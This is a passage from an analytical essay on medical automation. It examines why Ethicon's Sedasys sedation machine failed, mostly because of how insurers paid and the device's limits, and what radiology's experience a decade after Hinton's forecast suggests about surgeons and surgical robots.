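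The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 on condition that an anaesthesia professional was on site to respond to an emergency. It also set out the studies Ethicon would need to get this condition removed. One would check in 866 patients whether staff responded to the machine's alarms, and a single confirmed failure would keep the condition in place. Another had to show, in 7,430 patients, that no more than one in 1,000 needed rescue by an anaesthesia professional. The first study had enrolled only 51 patients when it ended, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sedasys Post Approval Study Users Response to System Alarms*. Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and Ethicon withdrew it in March 2016.

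### Why Sedasys failed

Anaesthesiologists usually get the blame for the failure of Sedasys. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Anesthesiologist Suffers a Painful Defeat* (2016) attributes it to poor sales and to resistance from doctors and nurses, but adds that nobody knows how much the resistance affected sales. It also reports that the society dropped its opposition once the company agreed to limit the machine to procedures such as colonoscopy. That concession seems smaller in light of FDA records, which show that the agency was already reviewing Sedasys for those same examinations in 2008.

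Money explains more of why Sedasys sold poorly. Gapinski (2016), writing in a magazine for outpatient surgery centres, reports that Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional. Insurers paid the anaesthesia professional a separate fee, but the clinic had to cover Sedasys out of its fixed payment for the whole procedure. A clinic doing 2,000 colonoscopies a year would have spent $300,000 to $400,000 on Sedasys, while insurers would have saved $1.2 million to $4 million in anaesthesia fees. The machine itself could cost up to $200,000.

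Its performance also disappointed some users. Mahmoud and Mason (2018), in *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, explain that Sedasys could reduce a dose by itself but not increase one, that its dosing schedule was too slow for short examinations, and that it was approved only for moderate sedation. Both are anaesthesiologists, but a gastroenterologist also had complaints. Michael Volk of Loma Linda University told Gapinski that his hospital had cut back its use of Sedasys to patients who were hard to sedate in the usual way, because it added cost and took longer to set up. But Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle used it in more than 8,000 procedures and found that both efficiency and patient satisfaction improved.

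Safety problems don't seem to have ended Sedasys. Ethicon denied that safety played any part, and Virginia Mason's head of gastroenterology said the company had told the hospital that the decision was "driven purely by economics". The device had a recall in the FDA's most serious class in 2015, but ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* gives the reason as disinfectants that had damaged the plastic of the control unit. Johnson & Johnson was also cutting jobs and restructuring its device business at the time. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* identifies a lack of market demand as the root cause, and lists the society's opposition and the small number of eligible procedures under that heading.

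On this evidence, the main cause was probably the way insurers paid, followed by the machine's limitations. Opposition may have contributed to the FDA's caution and put off some buyers, but Ethicon never released its sales figures, so nobody can measure the effect. Sedasys therefore gives Singer only partial support. The anaesthesiologists had a fee to protect and fought a cheaper competitor, but the FDA found a danger in the trial data similar to the one they had warned about.

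The payment problem could easily recur in surgery. American insurers usually pay the surgeon separately from the hospital. A hospital that replaced the surgeon with a robot would have to buy and maintain the robot, while the insurer saved the surgeon's fee. Unless insurers passed some of that saving on to hospitals, surgeons could keep operating for years after a better and cheaper robot became available, even if they never lobbied against it.

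### Radiologists ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly outperform them within five years. A decade later, radiologists are still in demand. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts their average pay in the United States at $571,000 in 2025. *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (Assodigitale, 2026) cites a projection that their numbers will grow by at least 26% over the next three decades. The shortage of 600 imaging technologists around San Francisco that Jones (2026) highlights in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* doesn't test Hinton's forecast, because technologists run the scanners and his forecast was about the doctors who interpret the scans.

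Hinton was badly wrong about jobs but less wrong about what the software would be able to do, and radiologists' work has changed a good deal. By early 2026, about three-quarters of the 1,400 FDA-authorised AI-enabled devices were for radiology. Kay Wu's *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (2026) describes systems that find abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans to the front of the queue and sometimes draft an interpretation. In Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, says AI is now about as good as a general radiologist at reading emergency scans of the chest, bones and muscles, though not as good as a specialist in the field. Emergency doctors already use it where radiologists are scarce, and their diagnoses improve.

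Radiologists give several explanations for why AI hasn't replaced them. Ángel Morales, who coordinates the AI committee of Spain's radiology society, told Xataka that Hinton mistook the job for pattern recognition, and that radiologists also weigh the patient's history, decide what matters and take responsibility. In the terms used for surgeons, AI took over part of the performing, while the doctor still decides and answers for the result. Morales also said that European law forbids AI from replacing radiologists. That overstates the law, because Article 14 doesn't specify the overseer's profession.

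Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gives a hypothetical example of what a radiologist adds to an AI. Suppose the AI finds 95% of the nodules in a set of lung scans and radiologists find 90%. Out of 100 nodules, the AI misses five. A radiologist who found those as reliably as any others would catch four or five of them, and the pair would miss almost nothing. In practice she would probably catch fewer, because nodules that are hard for the AI are often hard for her too, and she might also dismiss some that the AI had found correctly.

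This argument transfers poorly to the operating room. Two readers can look at the same scan one after the other, compare their answers and take another day if they disagree, but a gallbladder can be removed only once, so a surgeon and a robot can't both do the operation and compare results. Radiology is therefore a better guide to whether surgeons will have work than to whether they will control what a robot does from one second to the next.

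Radiology's experience with employment is moderately encouraging for surgeons. José Luis del Cura, a former president of Spain's radiology society, said that AI has often increased demand for radiologists' reports. Better machines led doctors to order more scans, and false alarms created further work. Surgery has even more room to grow, because people around the world need about 143 million operations a year that they don't get, according to *Evolving surgical teams*. If robots performed a tenth of those and one patient in 400 needed rescue, the illustrative rate used earlier, surgeons would have nearly 36,000 more emergencies each year. Most would happen in places that have few surgeons, and where hospitals can't afford a robot that often costs more than $1 million.

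The past ten years in radiology also don't rule out a change in the next ten. An economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most jobs were reasonably safe, but made an exception for AI that becomes generally as capable as people. Such an AI could take a patient's history, weigh the risks and explain them, and surgeons would then have to defend their role outside the operating room as well as inside it.
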